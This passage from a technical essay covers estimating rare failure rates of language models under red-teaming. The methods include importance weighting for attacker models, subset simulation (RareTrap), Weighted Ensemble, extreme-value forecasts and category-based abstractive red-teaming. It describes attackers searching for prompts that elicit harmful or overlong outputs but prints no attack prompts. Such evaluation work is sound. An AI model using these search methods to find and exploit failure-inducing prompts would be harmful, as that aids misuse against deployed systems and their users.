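For example, suppose an attacker picks one of 1,000 plans at random. Each plan names a different prompt, which the attacker then writes with probability 0.999. Otherwise it writes one of the other 999 prompts at random. All 1,000 prompts cause failures, and users send each with probability 10⁻⁹, so μ is 10⁻⁶. The simplest r ignores the prompt and equals q(h), the attacker's probability of picking the plan. The weight is then p(x)/q(x | h), which is about 10⁻⁹ when the prompt is the one the plan names and about 10⁻³ when it isn't. Mismatches occur in only one draw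 in 1,000 on average, so a run of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, and its estimate is then about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times too low. If r instead gives 90% of its probability to the plan that names the prompt and splits the rest evenly among the other plans, the same run gives about 9 × 10⁻⁷.

A reasonable r is easy to train. The attacker can generate any number of prompts with their reasoning without querying the target, and a language model can learn from these pairs to write reasoning that fits a given prompt. But r's errors add up over long reasoning. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, they multiply the number of prompts needed by roughly exp(KL(r‖q(h | x))), with the divergence averaged over the failing prompts. If r diverges by 0.02 nats per token, 500 tokens of reasoning add 10 nats, which means about 22,000 times as many prompts. An attacker that reasons briefly or not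 at all may therefore give a better estimate even if it finds fewer failures.

More computation can also reduce the extra variance. The evaluator draws K − 1 further guesses from r, adds the real h as the K-th, and computes

w = p(x) / ((1/K) Σ q(h_k, x)/r(h_k | x)).

The estimate of μ stays unbiased, and w approaches p(x)/q(x) as K grows. The K values of h must include the real one. Without it, the denominator is an unbiased estimate of q(x), but its reciprocal is too large on average, so the estimate of μ is too.

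The same weights work for an attacker that revises its prompt, with the earlier drafts as h. If the attacker also reads the target's reply to each draft, the replies are hidden steps as well, and the evaluator can't get their probabilities from a closed target. These probabilities cancel in the weight if r gives each draft a probability that doesn't depend on the reply to it, and uses the target's own distribution for the reply. The evaluator could also count every draft as a separate prompt, weighted by its probability given everything before it. This estimate is unbiased, but revisions usually stay close to the previous draft, so most of the total weight would fall on abrupt changes of subject that the attacker hardly ever makes.

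All of this requires a record of the hidden steps and their probabilities. If a commercial model returns only its final prompt, or a summary of its reasoning, the evaluator can't compute q(h, x) either.

### Probabilities with only a bound

Diffusion language models don't write from left to right. A common kind starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses models of this type to write red-teaming prompts. The probability of a prompt is a sum over all the orders in which the model could have filled the blanks, and the usual substitute is a lower bound,

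ln q(x) ≥ E[ln(q(h, x)/r(h | x))],

where h is the order, r picks orders at random, and the average is over r.

Using the lower bound in place of q(x) makes every weight too large. If the bound is 5 nats too low, the weight is about 150 times too large. The estimate errs on the high side for the failures the attacker covers, which is the safer direction. It isn't an upper limit on μ, however, because it still omits the failures the attacker doesn't cover.

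An evaluator who runs the generator can get a better estimate by recording the order in which it fills in the blanks and using the hidden-step weights with the same r. But the estimate comes out too low if the generator always fills in the blank it is most confident about, because a random-order r gives probability to orders that the generator never uses. Steering the generator toward prompts for a chosen response may make its output follow the model's own distribution only approximately, in which case a bound on the model's probabilities is not a bound on q.

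### Learning the weights from samples

With a closed attacker, an evolutionary search or a human red-teamer, the evaluator has prompts but no probabilities. A classifier can sometimes estimate the weights anyway. The evaluator mixes equal numbers of prompts from p and from the attacker and trains the classifier to predict the source of each. If D(x) is the ideal classifier's probability that x came from p, then

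D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), so p(x)/q(x) = D(x)/(1 − D(x)).

This needs no probabilities under p either, so p can be a log of real conversations.

The method breaks down when the two distributions barely overlap, as they normally do in red-teaming. Suppose all of the attacker's prompts have a true weight of 10⁻⁶, and the training set contains 100,000 prompts from each source. The expected number of prompts from p that resemble the attacker's is then 0.1. Nine out of ten training sets contain none, and in those the classifier can keep lowering its loss by moving D closer to zero, whether the true weight is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻³⁰. Measuring the weight to within 10% would take about 100 such prompts, and finding them would take about 100 million prompts from p. The target doesn't have to answer any of these prompts, and a large developer may have that many in its logs, but an outside evaluator usually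 won't.

Even with enough data, a classifier averages over prompts that it can't tell apart. If it recognizes an attack prompt only by its topic, it learns how common the topic is among users. The estimated failure probability is then too high if the attacker's wording causes failures more often than users' wording does.

Training a second attacker to imitate the first, as with discovery attackers, is often better because the copy's probabilities can be computed exactly. This requires new queries to the target, and the copy may not learn every kind of failure, especially if it is trained on only the few hundred prompts that a human team might write.

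### Adding up the prompts found

One statement about μ needs no knowledge of the attacker. Since μ is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all prompts, the same sum over the distinct failing prompts found so far can't exceed it:

μ ≥ Σ p(x) f(x), over the prompts found.

If responses are random, the evaluator has to measure f with new responses, because the search picked these prompts partly for their luck.

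The bound is valid for any search, but it is almost always too low to be useful. A 40-token prompt with an average log-probability of −3 per token has a probability of e⁻¹²⁰, or about 10⁻⁵². A million different prompts like it have a total probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. Only very short prompts contribute much. At the same average, a five-token prompt has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. When q is known, each prompt also provides evidence about similar prompts the attacker could have written, which is why the bounds from attacker training can be so much higher.

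The evaluator can raise the bound by finding larger sets of failing prompts. If a failure depends only on how a prompt begins, the evaluator can multiply the probability of the opening words by the failure rate over continuations drawn from p. Ten opening tokens with a log-probability of −3 each have a probability of about 10⁻¹³. This is 39 orders of magnitude higher than the probability of the full prompt, but the resulting bound is still far too small to matter.

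### Splitting and RareTrap

Other methods avoid q by sampling from p itself. Engineers developed one of these, subset simulation, for structural reliability. It approaches a rare event through rising thresholds, as GA-AMLS does with a model's activations. RareTrap, which Eshra and colleagues published in September 2026, applies subset simulation to prompts and needs only the target's responses.

As described earlier, RareTrap turns each random point from a Gaussian distribution into a prompt, using the token embeddings of a surrogate model. It then works as follows:

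1. Draw 1,000 points, turn each into a prompt of 40 surrogate tokens, and score the target's responses.
2. Keep the 100 points with the highest scores and set the threshold at the lowest of these.
3. From each of the 100, take nine steps of a random walk that would by itself preserve the Gaussian distribution, and reject any step whose response scores below the threshold. This brings the number of points back to 1,000.
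4. Repeat until the next threshold would reach the score that defines a failure. The estimate is 0.1 for each completed round, multiplied together, times the share of the current points that fail.

The points always follow p, restricted to prompts that score above the current threshold, so they need no reweighting. In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the score was the length of the response, and a failure was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. After these three rounds, about a third of the points failed, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, using 3,700 queries.

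Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models for two failures, overlong responses and repetitive ones, usually with two surrogates each. All 40 combinations of model, failure and surrogate reached the failure within four levels, counting the initial sample. In 16 of them, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts failed, so plain sampling was enough. With the same surrogate for every target, the probability of an overlong response ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, which ran past 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts. The probability was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's overlong responses, the hidden reasoning used up the whole budget, so the user would have received no text.

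Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain sampling on four combinations. For each, the average of five RareTrap runs fell inside the 95% interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons cover. The smallest estimate in their main experiments was 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, so the study doesn't show how well the method works at 10⁻⁶ or below.

At these probabilities the savings are moderate. If all 1,000 points in each round were independent, the estimate for Claude would have a relative error of about 17%, and plain sampling would need roughly 100,000 prompts to match it, or 28 times as many. But the points come from 100 short walks and resemble each other, so the real advantage is smaller. The advantage grows for rarer failures, because each further tenfold drop in probability adds only 900 queries.

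The results also depend on settings that have no single correct value. Changing these settings changes p, so the estimates can disagree and all be correct. Changing the surrogate changed one estimate by a factor of nearly 60. For Qwen3-14B with the smaller Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate, lengthening the prompts from 20 tokens to 80 lowered the probability of an overlong response from 1% to 0.09%. With Qwen3-14B as its own surrogate and a Gaussian of 100 dimensions instead of 200, some thresholds did not rise from one round to the next, and the study lists no estimate.

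Ties between scores can bias the estimate. If ties leave 30% of the responses at or above the threshold, the method still multiplies by 0.1, so the estimate for that round is three times too low. Response length rarely produces many ties and rises gradually toward a failure. A harmfulness score that is zero for nearly every response produces many ties and doesn't rise gradually, so rising thresholds would stall here for the same reason as in the cross-entropy method.

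Subset simulation could use a more realistic p, such as a language model fitted to user prompts. Each step of the random walk could then keep the first k tokens of a prompt, with k drawn independently of the prompt, and resample the rest from p given those tokens. This leaves the distribution p unchanged and doesn't require computing any prompt's probability. However, steps that rewrite most of the prompt would often produce prompts below the threshold, and steps that rewrite only the end would explore slowly.

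Liu and colleagues apply splitting to partial responses to one fixed prompt. Their Weighted Ensemble, from October 2026, starts many responses with equal weights. At checkpoints it groups the partial responses, copies those in promising groups, drops others, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps the same total weight. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but its precision depends on the grouping. For a toxic continuation with a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the best grouping shown for that prompt, based on the model's internal representations, needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone needed 2.6 times as many.

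Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples. Weighted Ensemble estimates that used internal representations were within about 3% of the reference values. Importance samples tuned to the old definition gave estimates about 60% too low at the lowest threshold, because their q had concentrated on the most toxic texts. An evaluator who revises the judge after an attack campaign faces the same problem and may have to retrain the attacker.

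### Extrapolating from ordinary prompts

One can also extrapolate instead of searching. Jones and colleagues draw m prompts from p and measure each one's failure probability f(x), which they call its elicitation probability. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but they vary, and the highest ones give an idea of what a larger sample would contain.

The forecast uses a transformed score, ψ = −ln(−ln f). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line,

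ln(share of prompts with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. Suppose the top hundredth of prompts starts at f = 10⁻⁸ and the top thousandth at 10⁻⁶. The exponent is then multiplied by 6/8, and on a straight line it is multiplied by the same factor each time prompts become ten times rarer. The top ten-thousandth therefore starts at 10⁻⁴·⁵, and the top millionth at about 10⁻²·⁵, or 0.3%.

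Averaging f over this whole curve gives μ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸. About 96% of that comes from prompts in the top thousandth, and a test with 1,000 prompts contains about one such prompt. So nearly all of the estimate depends on the assumption that the line stays straight.

A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer to each query, which takes a single pass through the model. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the largest such probability in sets of up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They report that 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

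The paper's quantity closest to μ is aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one response. For fresh random queries, this is 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of 20 on average, compared with about 300 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The forecasts are rough, but they require no attacker, weights or probabilities under p.

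The method can't be used to predict failures that follow a different pattern. For example, the target from the first section fails only on an odd style that makes up a millionth of user prompts. A sample of 1,000 prompts almost certainly contains none in that style, and the f values of the other prompts carry no information about it. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude. Their queries came from a model instructed to elicit harmful answers, so the forecasts apply to persistent misuse of that kind and not to ordinary traffic.

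Measuring f for every prompt takes a lot of computation when no single answer defines the failure. Jones and colleagues suggest estimating f by importance sampling over responses, and Angell and colleagues later did this for 7,725 paraphrased requests. They used 30% of the requests to predict the rest. If F(τ) is the share of requests with f at or below a level τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. If 1% of requests exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new requests does is 63%.

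### Counting categories instead of prompts

The sum over found prompts is so small because users almost never repeat an exact text. They do repeat kinds of request, so *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of user queries, described in ordinary language, that often lead to bad responses. One category might be requests in Chinese about family roles.

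They collected 1.4 million public user queries, including some from WildChat, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe ten attributes of each. They used these data to train one model to write category descriptions and another to write queries that fit a description. One of their two search methods applies reinforcement learning only to the model that writes descriptions, so the queries within a category stay as natural as the query-writing model can make them. The other method finds what the worst query-response pairs have in common, turns that into a new category, and tests variations of it.

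With the same budget of 102,400 queries to the target, both methods found categories with much worse average scores than random search did. Rahn and colleagues liken random search to simulating a deployment. Many of these categories look harmless. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered requests for funny names for women's courses with sexist stereotypes, and Llama-3.1-8B often predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a timeline of future technology.

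Rahn and colleagues argue that violations will occur in deployment if even a small share of user queries fall in a category that often causes them. As with the patterns in WeirdChat, a category's contribution to μ is its share of user prompts multiplied by the failure rate on those prompts. The calculation uses this share, which might be 10⁻⁵, instead of the probability of an individual prompt, which might be 10⁻⁵². Rahn and colleagues don't report these shares, so their findings don't yet bound μ.

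The probability that the category model gives to a description can't replace the missing probability. It measures how likely the model is to write that description, and every query fits many descriptions. For example, a tenth of all traffic might fit "The query asks for a list" even if the model writes that exact sentence only once in 10,000 tries.

A developer can measure the category's share of prompts by running a classifier over its logs. Suppose the classifier marks 200 of ten million logged prompts and people confirm that 100 of them belong to the category. The share is then about 10⁻⁵, assuming the classifier missed few. The developer can also send those 100 prompts to the target. If 30 fail, the category contributes about 3 × 10⁻⁶ to μ. This replay is safer than using the failure rate from the search, because generated queries may fail more or less often than users' own. The best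 category's rate in the search can also be too high by chance, because the search scores each category on only 16 queries and the budget covers up to 6,400 categories. If every category had a true failure rate of 10%, the best would probably still show at least seven failures out of 16.

The same procedure works for failures from any source, including a closed attacker or a person. Someone describes the kind of prompt that failed, and the developer counts and replays the matches. If a category has no matches among ten million independent prompts, its share is below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence, and it can't add more than that to μ, at least until users change what they ask. The count can't measure the contribution of categories that nobody has thought to describe.
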